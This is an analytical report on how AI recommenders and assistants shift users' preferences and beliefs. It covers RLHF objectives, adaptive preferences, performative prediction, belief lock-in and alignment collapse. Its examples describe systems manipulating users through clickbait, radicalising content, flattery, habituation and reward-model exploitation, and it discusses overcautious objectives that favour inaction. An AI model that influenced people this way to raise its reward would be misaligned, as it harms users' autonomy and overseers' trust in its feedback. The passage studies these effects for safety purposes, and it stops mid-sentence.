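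Shortening the horizon to one step, as the myopic objective does, doesn't prevent all harmful influence, because it can favor clickbait. A misleading headline gets a higher immediate reward than a real news story, but the user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and rewards them less. A system that optimizes only the next step serves clickbait to every user who isn't yet disillusioned, whereas one that optimizes over a longer horizon mostly avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for building up an addiction that takes weeks to form, so it may replace one bad kind of influence with another.

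It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The system optimized only one step at a time, but its predictions took later steps into account. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining an accurate predictor on data from the latest version of the system, the system converges on the best long-horizon policy. In practice, predictions are imperfect and user behaviour keeps changing, so it is unclear how closely real recommenders match this result.

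### Earlier, later and hypothetical selves

Final reward evaluates a policy by the preferences a person has at the end, after the policy has influenced them. Even with a horizon of one step, the best policy under this objective shows Bob the content, because he becomes a conspiracy theorist who scores that step at 100, while doing nothing would have earned 10. The objective ignores his original score of −100 for that step.

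Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if the developer first measures his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps feeding him conspiracy content and pushes him back if he recovers by chance. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's first answers could similarly encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have questioned eventually.

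Using the initial reward doesn't even remove the incentive to change people, as the paper shows with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to, and once he becomes a poet he will hate it. An assistant that scores his whole life by his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although from then on he would score his life at −10 per step.

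Natural-shift reward allows for *natural drift*, the change in preferences that would have happened without the system. The therapy patient could outgrow his first answers if he would have done so unaided. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so a system trained on this objective would also make him an unhappy poet. Developers also have to estimate the preferences this objective uses, because nobody observes them.

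The constrained objective would leave Derek alone, because making him a poet changes what he wants. It is too strict for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor undecided, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think staying undecided is worst. The constraint still rules out persuasion, because persuasion would change how Taylor's preferences evolve.

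### A privileged self, or a veto for every self

A developer could instead count only the preferences a person has in one chosen state of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, appeals to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be, but nobody can interview people in that state. Even a well-chosen state of mind can lead to bad results. If the preferences of Derek's ambitious self are the ones that count, the system makes him a poet again.

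Choosing which version of a person should judge also requires more information than the scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same scores, and they change in the same way from step to step. Many people would side with the energised Diana but with Bob in his natural state. A rule based only on the scores and how they change can't give both answers, because the two cases are identical in those respects.

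ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", gives every reachable self a veto. Formally, a policy π must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t(\theta)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t r_t(\theta)\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

This objective handles Taylor's case well, since it allows the assistant to persuade Taylor towards either career. For both Bob and Diana, it permits only inaction. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always qualifies under this objective, so it would often recommend doing nothing. The claim that inaction always qualifies is not quite right. Inaction is always as good as itself, but the objective also requires that no other policy improve on the chosen one, which rules out inaction in Taylor's case. Their worry about too much caution still holds.

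A veto can also come from a version of the person who will never exist, because every state of mind the system could produce counts, whether or not the system produces it. If the assistant could also make Taylor hate all work, that possible Taylor would prefer staying stuck and could block both careers. A more persuasive system could therefore have fewer permitted ways to help, even if it never used its extra power.

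Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to balance caution against reliance on contested judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They hope assistants can strike acceptable, if not optimal, balances, as people do for one another without a settled theory.

### Which objective RLHF resembles

Which objective ordinary RLHF most resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, it is closest to final reward, because the annotator reads the whole answer before judging it. Before she judges, the model can write text that flatters her or hides information from her. If each turn in a conversation is a step, it is closest to myopic reward, because standard training maximises only the score of the next reply.

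Other ways of collecting and using feedback would be closer to other objectives. Collecting a thumbs-up after every turn and training on the conversation's total would be close to real-time reward. Fitting a personal reward model before a long series of conversations, then training on it, would be close to initial reward.

Carroll and colleagues present these matches as interpretations. They admit that treating each token as a step stretches the idea of preference change, because it treats every new token as a chance to influence the annotator's preferences. That reading also assumes that annotators return to the same state of mind before each answer. All the matches assume that the system can infer the state of mind of whoever gives the feedback, and that people change in similar ways. Without those assumptions, the reward model combines the judgments of many people in many states of mind,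 and the result matches no one's judgment. The paper therefore gives developers a reason to check for influence incentives, but it doesn't establish which ones RLHF creates in practice.

### When a preference's cause counts against it

Most of these objectives select preferences by who holds them and when. The natural-shift and constrained objectives do depend on what caused a preference to change, but they don't distinguish a good teacher's influence from a manipulator's. Distinguishing them requires a criterion for what makes a cause bad.

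The classic discussion is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's *adaptive*. His case against relying on them can be set out in four steps:

1. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them.
2. He neither learned anything about the grapes nor decided to change his tastes. The change happened behind his back.
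3. When a lack of options has produced someone's contentment in this way, the contentment isn't evidence that the lack is harmless.
4. So a planner who keeps the grapes out of reach can't justify it by pointing out that the fox is content.

The same could happen with chatbots. If every assistant flatters, users who once wanted blunt criticism may stop wanting it because they can't get it. Their approval would then be weak evidence in favour of flattery.

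The first step is a causal claim that may be false in a given case, since the users might have lost interest in criticism anyway. The second excludes changes that Elster thought legitimate, such as learning from experience or deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended.

Most of the dispute concerns the third step and what follows from it. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that people who live with poverty or subordination may adjust their desires to it, so governments should consider what people are able to do, not just how satisfied they are. Critics reply that every preference has causes, and that many of these causes are limits on what people can choose. People grow fond of the town where they happen to live and marry someone from the few thousand people they have met. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argued that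 many adaptive preferences are rational and that the person who holds them should judge which are good. Elizabeth Barnes warned in the same year that talk of adaptive preferences makes it easy to dismiss disabled people who say their lives go well.

The reply that every preference has causes is a strong objection to the idea that a planner may override adaptive preferences. It is a much weaker objection to Elster's fourth step, which only rules out using contentment as evidence. That step depends on whether people would also have ended up content under the alternative policy, as Ana would have been with opera.

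To go further and discount the preference itself, a developer needs a test for bad causes. Elster suggested checking whether the preference reverses when the options change back. Someone who has learned from living in both the city and the country should keep her preference when she moves, while someone who merely adapts will prefer wherever she is. A developer could apply this test by giving users a blunt assistant again. But harmless preferences may also reverse, and one that a system has instilled thoroughly may never do so. Bob and Diana both revert as soon as the system stops, so this test can't distinguish them either.

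L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have proposed another test, under which a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge may also change how people judge the outcome, so he asked for their approval both before and after. Carroll and colleagues describe the veto in ParetoUD as a generalisation of his idea to long sequences of actions. Requiring both approvals would have protected Bob but also left Diana on the couch.

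Preference changes caused by false beliefs are easier to deal with. When a person's reports change, Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring each step as the person would score it with correct beliefs. That would discount Bob's new preferences if they are based on a false belief, such as that the moon landing was faked. It wouldn't help with Ana's marches or with a user who knows all the facts and has come to like praise.

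### Weighing past, present and future selves

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to sort a person's earlier preferences by whether they are conditional on their own persistence. Someone whose desire to swim tonight is conditional loses nothing by staying at home if she no longer feels like it by evening. Other desires are unconditional. Parfit wrote that as a young man he had wanted to be a poet even if he later lost the desire. He also imagined a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and to lose his ideals. The nobleman signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let his older self revoke it.

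Alice's first instruction is like the nobleman's document because she gave it to bind her later self. Most instructions to a chatbot are more like the plan to go swimming. An assistant could ask which kind a user means, for example whether she wants blunt criticism only while she enjoys it or even after she tires of it. Asking would settle many everyday cases but not Bob's, because both of his selves have unconditional preferences about how the system should treat the other.

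Parfit also discussed the view that a person should act on her present aims without giving special weight to her future ones. Carroll and colleagues compare this view to initial reward, recalculated at each step. Parfit thought the alternative of judging a life as a whole, from no particular time, was impossible in practice because people make every evaluation at a specific time.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise. Each past, present or future self has its own utility function u_i, and the person chooses the option o with the highest weighted sum:

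$$U(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

When outcomes are uncertain, she averages them, weighted by probability. Unlike ParetoUD, this method lets a large gain for one self outweigh a small loss for another.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If Bob's natural self has weight w and his conspiracy-theorist self has weight 1 − w, showing the content scores 100 − 200w per step and doing nothing scores 110w − 100. Showing the content scores higher unless w is above about 65%, so with equal weights the system would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Anyone who wants the opposite result for Diana has to weight her selves differently, although her numbers are the same as Bob's.

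Giving equal weight to a person's preferences at every moment of their life would be even worse, because the system could change the person to favor what it does. If it shows Bob the content at each of ten steps, he will be a conspiracy theorist at nine of them. Weighting preferences by how they came about can avoid this, but it requires a test for bad causes, and researchers on adaptive preferences have not agreed on one.

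Carroll and colleagues raise two more problems. If the person resets her weights at each decision, she may make plans that she won't carry out. Her utilities may also reflect what she thinks of her other selves. Bob's −100 may partly express how little he wants the happy conspiracy theorist to count, and giving the conspiracy theorist a low weight would then count the same objection twice.

Pettigrew wrote about choices people make for themselves, such as whether to become a parent. A person making such a choice has some authority to decide how much her future self matters to her. A developer who decides how much weight to give the present and future selves of millions of users doesn't have that authority, and would profit from giving more weight to the selves who like the product.

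### Judging the path of change

Kanwal and Tran ask which ways of changing a person are acceptable, rather than which of her selves is the right one. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments. They separate a person's preferences θ_t from her beliefs b_t, and divide preferences into layers: momentary wants, goals, identity and values. The system pursues her well-being over the whole period, as best it can estimate it, but uses only policies that meet five constraints.

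*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers, as when someone takes a job to support her family and the hours keep her away from them. With D_coh measuring the conflict at each step in context s_t, and γ discounting later steps, the rule is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

The weakness is that a system could remove Diana's conflict by persuading her that she never cared about fitness.

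*Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back, at the end of the period, on everything that happened (τ). The constraint is D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl. It has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist will look back with approval.

*Bounded influence* compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline π₀:

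$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}$$

Here d is a measure of distance, B is a total budget, and δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change. A zero budget would come close to the constrained objective, while a positive one would allow Taylor's assistant. The baseline could be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor for an educational system.

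The formulas need revision, though. The cap δ_max limits how far preferences can move from the baseline, not how fast. A lasting change uses up budget at every step, so even a new love of reading would eventually exceed any fixed budget B. Because the comparison uses averages, a developer who applied it across all users could miss a system that pushed half of them towards praise and the other half equally far away from it.

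*Epistemic integrity* requires that the expected error in beliefs that shape preferences doesn't grow from one step to the next. This constraint can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because it uses information that their scores leave out, namely the accuracy of their beliefs. Conspiracy content makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, but a nudge to exercise needn't affect the accuracy of Diana's. As written, the constraint is too strict, because people forget things and so even a system that did nothing could violate it. Comparing the errors with those under a baseline would fix that. The constraint would still allow a planner to give Ana her taste for marches without telling her anything false.

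*Empowerment under uncertainty* means keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for it, but they include her ability to revise her beliefs and preferences among the options worth protecting. That could count against the planner if he had cut Ana off from every other kind of music.

The five constraints are more useful together than separately, because a policy that satisfies one may violate another. Kanwal and Tran present these as one possible set and leave the thresholds, distance measure and baseline open. They also note that how people would have developed without intervention is a poor standard when that development includes addiction or discrimination.

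Somebody still has to decide how much influence is too much, and users are the obvious people to ask. The system may influence their answers too, so a developer would do better to ask them before they start using it and again after some time away from it.

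## What happens when a system is retrained on the preferences it has influenced

A developer can retrain a system without deciding which preferences should count. If the system influenced what people said or wanted, that influence enters the next round of training data. Over many rounds, the influence may fade, persist or grow, depending on what the system changed.

### One person and one number

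Suppose an assistant can set its level of praise anywhere from 0 to 10. A user wants 0, and the assistant starts at 10. When the developer asks her what level she wants, her answer lies between her own preference and what she has been getting:

$$\text{response}=0.2\times\text{want}+0.8\times\text{offer}$$

She answers 8, so the developer sets the next version to 8.

Perhaps the praise changes only her answers, and she still wants 0. After a week at level 10, she misjudges how little praise she would be happy with and answers 8. After a week at 8, she answers 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The offers run 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and tend to 0. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining error, so retraining eventually gives her what she wanted, even if the developer never finds out that her answers were distorted.

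Now suppose her preference itself moves to the level she names. After the first round she wants 8 and gets 8. She then answers 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 = 8, so what she wants and what she gets both stay at 8.

The developer sees the same first answer, 8, in both cases. After that, the case in which her preference moved looks more successful, because the assistant gives her exactly what she asks for. But this agreement doesn't show that she got what she originally wanted, since they would have agreed on 4 if the assistant had started at 5.

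Her preference might also move only part of the way towards each answer. If it moves a fraction m of the way, she and the assistant end up agreeing on 8m/(0.2 + 0.8m):

| How far her preference moves towards each answer | Offers in the first four rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 | 0 |
| A tenth of the way | 10, 8, 6.56, 5.52 | 2.9 |
| A quarter of the way | 10, 8, 6.8, 6.08 | 5 |
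| All the way | 10, 8, 8, 8 | 8 |

Retraining corrects most of the mistake as the offers fall from 10 to 5.52, but the small shifts in the user's preferences add up, and she ends almost three points from where she started. A developer who saw only the falling offers might miss this change and think that retraining was just correcting the mistake.

### Stable models and best models

The general theory of such loops began with predictive models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also gives the example of recommendations, which shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

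Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point Z. Its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Ordinary retraining aims at something else. It takes the data that the current model θ_t produced as given and finds the model that fits them best:

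$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it has influenced returns the same model. Such a model fits those data as well as any model could, but a different model might lead to data that are easier to fit.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. Before each flip, the model sees a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own effect on the coin and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. A stable model has to match the true probability, so θ = μ + εθ. The best model also takes into account how θ changes the coin. The solutions are

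$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model gives heads a probability of 64.3% when X is 1, and heads comes up that often. The optimal model gives heads a probability of 75%, but heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. Its average loss is still lower (0.225 compared with 0.230), because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and lopsided coins are easier to predict.

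If the data are people's preferences, a performatively optimal system may therefore do well by making people more predictable. It is "optimal" only in the sense that its loss is low, which doesn't mean that people get what they want.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues call the response ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far. They also assume that the loss curves upwards by at least γ around its minimum, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from the data of θ, then

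$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert\le \varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

When ε < γ/β, retraining brings any two models closer together, so it converges to the same stable point from any starting model. The user whose answers shift but whose preference stays at 0 meets this condition. With half the squared difference as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.8, so each round multiplies the error by 0.8.

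When ε is larger, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 if it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Users would cause the same alternation if they always wanted the opposite of what they had just had, asking a blunt assistant for praise and a flattering one for bluntness.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. The two are close when the data respond weakly to the model, but can be far apart when the response is strong. In the coin example with μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.44, the stable θ is about 0.09 and the optimal one is about 0.42.

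*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), adds that optimality is hard to certify. A developer can test for stability by retraining the model on the data it brings about and checking whether the model changes. To show that a model is optimal, the developer would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data it would bring about. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how data respond to different deployed models. Developers therefore have little basis for assuming that ε is small enough in a product they already retrain.

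The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data each time it is deployed. The user whose preference moves violates this assumption. If offered 8, she would have answered 6.4 before her preference changed, but she answers 8 afterwards. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown and colleagues in which the new data depend on both the model and the previous data. In this setting, a stable pair is a model and a data distribution that leave each other unchanged.

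Any level of praise can be stable once the user has come to want it. If the loss measures the gap between the praise she asks for and the praise she gets, it is zero when both are 8 and when both are 0, so both levels are optimal in the long run. Nothing in the loss favours her original preference. A developer who thinks that preference should count has to include it in the objective, as Carroll and colleagues do with their initial reward.

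### From predictions to policies

An assistant's actions can change what happens next as well as how people score it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both the rewards and the way the environment changes depend on the policy in use. V(π, π′) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, from following policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy earns more in the environment that π produces, and performatively optimal if it maximizes V(π, π).

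They show the difference with two actions, which we can think of as criticism and praise. If the assistant criticises with probability θ, criticism earns a reward of 1/2 − εθ and praise earns 1/2 + εθ, so users value praise more when the assistant doesn't always give it. With ε = 0.2, the best policy criticises a quarter of the time. Criticism then earns 0.45 and praise 0.55, for an average reward of 0.525.

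Retraining moves the assistant away from this policy. It treats the two rewards as fixed, and because the reward for praise is higher, the assistant stops criticizing. Praise then loses its extra value, and its reward falls to 0.5. Criticism would now also receive 0.5, so bringing it back would not increase the reward, and always praising is stable.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. But with five states, a discount factor of 0.95 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, their formula gives a penalty coefficient λ above 5.8 million, even if rewards never exceed 1. The proof therefore offers developers little reassurance, although this is a worst-case bound and retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty.

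Retraining can also get stuck at its starting point. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an environment with five states and four actions in which the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. The starting policy chose each action a quarter of the time, so every action earned 0.25. Each action was also equally likely to lead to any of the five states. No action looked better than another, and retraining never changed the policy.

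A policy that always took the same action would have earned 1 per step. Chen and Huang's objective also included a bonus for unpredictable choices, but this makes little difference to the comparison. With the bonus, the starting policy earns about 0.94 and the single-action policy still earns 1. Their algorithm, which searches for the performative optimum, found better policies from the same starting policy.

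It is less clear whether such a policy would be better for people. Suppose the four actions are tones of voice, and people enjoy a tone more the more often they hear it. The algorithm would earn more reward by choosing one tone and letting people grow used to it. That is a fourfold improvement by the preferences people have afterwards, but no improvement by the preferences they started with, which value every tone at 0.25. Retraining doesn't find this way of increasing reward by changing people's tastes, and some people would prefer that it doesn't.

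### False beliefs that return as evidence

A chatbot trained on answers from all its users can also pass one person's distorted answers on to others. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this can lead a whole population to settle on a false belief, with people so confident in it that new evidence hardly changes their minds.

The model has N − 1 people and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's latest estimate. The AI pools the people's estimates and broadcasts the result. Everyone weights each estimate by its attached confidence, but may discount that confidence. The AI multiplies each person's confidence by λ1, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ2. A factor of 1 means trusting the other's estimates as much as one's own.

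The trouble is double counting. A person's belief enters the AI's estimate, and when that estimate reaches her, she treats it as independent evidence. Suppose each person has confidence q. The AI adds these up to (N − 1)λ1q, and each person then gets back

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\,q$$

If (N − 1)λ1λ2 exceeds 1, each round trip multiplies people's existing confidence, while new measurements add only a fixed amount. With 100 people and both trust factors at 0.2, confidence quadruples each trip and grows about a millionfold in ten. Early errors then carry too much weight for later measurements to correct. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of converging on the truth is 0 above this threshold and 1 at or below it.

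Qiu and colleagues describe the condition as relatively weak, because 100 people need trust factors of only slightly more than 0.1. But this assumes that the AI counts each person's estimate as separate evidence. If it takes an average instead, so that (N − 1)λ1 = 1, lock-in requires λ2 to exceed 1, so people must trust the AI more than themselves. The same is true of a personal assistant with one user if it trusts her as much as itself. They acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so adding users doesn't automatically cause a system to meet the condition.

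They also simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, including one where opinions had started in two opposing camps, they converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

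This shows that the loop can produce convergence without anyone intending it, but the conditions favoured that result. The researchers told the agents to consult the authority, presented it as an expert, and set how much the agents should trust it. The agents received no new evidence about the topics, and in the mathematical model new evidence keeps people close to the truth. The researchers also did not retrain any model on the agents' opinions.

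The team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed messages that seemed to come from automated applications, extracted the concepts that users mentioned, and measured how widely these ranged, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

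The researchers' first hypothesis was that this diversity would fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, though the direction of change for GPT-3.5-turbo depended on the measure of diversity. They considered whether people had moved specialised tasks from one model to the other, but thought this couldn't explain such a large difference in moral and political concepts.

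Their second hypothesis was that diversity would decline faster after the website switched to a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who the user was and how long they had been using the site. In that analysis, all six measures pointed to a decline, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

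Besides having different training data, a new version may write differently, refuse different requests or be better at certain tasks, and any of these could change what people ask about. The researchers say they aren't certain why diversity dropped and call for randomised experiments. WildChat records what people typed, which may not be what they believe. Someone who asks the chatbot less about religion may hold the same religious views as before.

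The mathematical model best fits cases where users' reports have changed. In the business-plan example, some users falsely believed that warm replies were the thorough ones. If the assistant learns this belief from their feedback and repeats it to other users, those users may adopt it, and their feedback will then seem to confirm it.

The model applies less well to preferences. Two users can want different amounts of praise without either being wrong, so if they come to want the same amount, neither has necessarily made a mistake. The guarantee of recovery doesn't apply either. Below the threshold, people return to the truth because new measurements keep correcting them. A person whose preference has moved gets no such correction, because the feelings she consults have changed. The user who came to want a praise level of 8 did so without other users, double counting or a threshold.

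### When people stay the same and the reward model goes wrong

Retraining can go wrong even if people's preferences and judgments never change. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study a loop in which true utility stays fixed but the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns from. In this report's terms, this is a case of changed options.

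Every reward model gives some outputs higher scores than they deserve. The policy learns to produce those outputs, so they come to dominate the data for the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can then reinforce the errors even when human judgments are accurate, a result they call *alignment collapse*. In their small simulations, it was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued, presumably because such a model can correct one error only by making another. A larger reward model could make standard training substantially better.

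They trace the problem to something that standard training ignores. Each output earns a score now, but it also changes the reward model that will score later outputs. A policy that took both effects into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\,I(x,y)\rangle$$

The vector I(x, y) describes how the reward model's parameters would move if the output y to prompt x had slightly more weight in retraining. The vector ḡ is the direction in which moving those parameters would raise the policy's average score fastest. Their inner product, the *steering term*, is positive if retraining on the output would raise the policy's future scores and negative if it would lower them. Standard training omits this term, so it pushes the policy toward high scores that accurate feedback would soon reduce.

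Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, restores the steering term. They argue that this makes the policy correct itself, because it accounts for the later fall in overrated outputs' scores. But the exact term rewards high future scores whether or not they are accurate, so, as they note, it would give a bonus to outputs that cause the reward model to overrate them. If the reward model is too simple to learn accurate scores, a foresighted policy might be able to exploit that too.

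The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they approximate it by asking how training on an output would change that output's own score. If the reward model learns by reducing its squared error, one small step on the output changes the score by an amount proportional to

$$-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$$

where ∇r describes how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The correction is negative if the score is too high and positive if it is too low. Suppose one answer is worth 5 but scores 8, and another is worth 7 but scores 6. Standard training favours the first. If the squared sensitivity and the strength of the correction are both 1, the corrected scores are 5 and 7, and training favours the better answer.

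This correction needs U, but a developer who knew U wouldn't need a reward model. The team therefore developed a *lookahead* version, which compares an output's scores from the last two versions of the reward model. If the score has fallen, the output was probably overrated, so the correction lowers the score further. If the score has risen, the correction raises it further.

The experiment trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, one with a correction to the score and one without. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers and then trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of Llama supplied the preferences that people would normally give. The trained policies then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and another language model compared their answers.

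The version with access to the simulated preferences beat standard training by 440 answers to 256, with 121 ties. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of foresight, because that version also used the source of those preferences to choose among its answers, and standard training didn't. The lookahead version had no such advantage and won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The reported p-value for this result, 0.029, comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.057. The team also trained only the final layer of the reward model, which limits what it can learn, and their simulations suggest collapse is most likely under such limits. They describe the language-model experiments as a proof of concept.

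The lookahead correction also depends on people's preferences staying fixed. In the business-plan example, the flattering answer's lead over the plain one rose from 0 to 0.85 between two rounds of feedback. The correction would treat this rise as a sign that the old reward model had underrated flattery, and would favour flattery even more. That would be reasonable if the flattering answers had improved. But if weeks of praise had changed what users wanted, the correction would push the policy further in the direction it had already moved those users.

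## Estimating how preferences respond to the system

The lookahead correction fails when a developer mistakes a change in what users want for an improvement in the answers. To avoid that mistake, the developer needs to know how much of any change in feedback the system caused, and how feedback would change under a different policy. The developer can't learn either from feedback gathered under a single policy, however much they collect.

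### What one deployed policy can't reveal

Suppose 50% of users prefer the flattering answer to the plain one in January and 68% do in April, and all of them used the same assistant in between. The rise of 18 percentage points is the sum of the natural drift and the *induced shift*, the part that the assistant caused. The assistant may have caused all 18 points or none of them. Tastes might even have drifted 5 points towards plain answers, in which case the assistant caused 23. Asking more users in April would measure the rise more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of it the assistant caused.

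Statisticians call this an *identification problem*: different explanations predict exactly the same data, so more data of the same kind can't decide between them. The problem also affects forecasts about policies that nobody has tried. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study predictions that influence outcomes, such as a bank's estimate of the risk that a borrower will default. In a simple version of their model, the outcome is

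$$Y=g(X)+a\hat Y+\text{noise}$$

where X is what the bank knows about a person, g(X) is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction, Ŷ is the prediction, and a is the strength of its influence. If the bank always makes the same prediction for the same X, no amount of data can separate aŶ from g(X), because Ŷ never varies unless X does.

For an assistant, Ŷ would be how it treats a user. Suppose it always praises novices at level 8 and experts at level 2, on a scale from 0 to 10. After three months, novices want level 7 and experts want level 4. Novices may want more praise than experts regardless of how much they get. Or everyone may start out wanting 3 and come to want half a point more for each point they receive, which gives 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 and 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. If the developer gave everyone level 2, novices would still want 7 under the first explanation but would come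 to want 4 under the second.

Ignoring the influence adds more loss the further the new policy is from the old one. If the loss is half the squared error, the extra loss is a²d²/2, where a is the strength of the influence and d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. Doubling either a or d therefore quadruples the extra loss.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which existing records can be enough. First, the deployed model's predictions may have been partly random, so that it treated similar people differently. Second, its predictions may come in steps. If users get level 8 for their first ten conversations and level 2 afterwards, people just before and just after the switch are similar but get very different treatment. Third, the treatment may depend on people's characteristics in a more complicated way than their tastes do, so that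 the same complicated pattern in their answers would reveal the treatment's influence. This third condition is hard to check because it requires knowing how simply people's tastes depend on their characteristics.

All three require the developer to have recorded what the model predicted for each person. For a chatbot, that means recording which version each user talked to and how it replied. The analysis also assumes that each prediction affects only the person it is about.

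### Random assignment, with one group on a baseline policy

A developer can create the necessary randomness on purpose. Suppose it recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns half to the new assistant and half to a baseline policy, such as an older, blunter version. In January, 50% of each group prefer the flattering answer. In April, everyone judges the same pair of answers, and 68% of the new assistant's users choose the flattering one, compared with 56% of the baseline group. The baseline group's 6-point increase is the drift, since it happened without the new assistant. The induced shift is the 12-point difference between the groups in April.

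Chance could have produced part of that difference. Its standard error is

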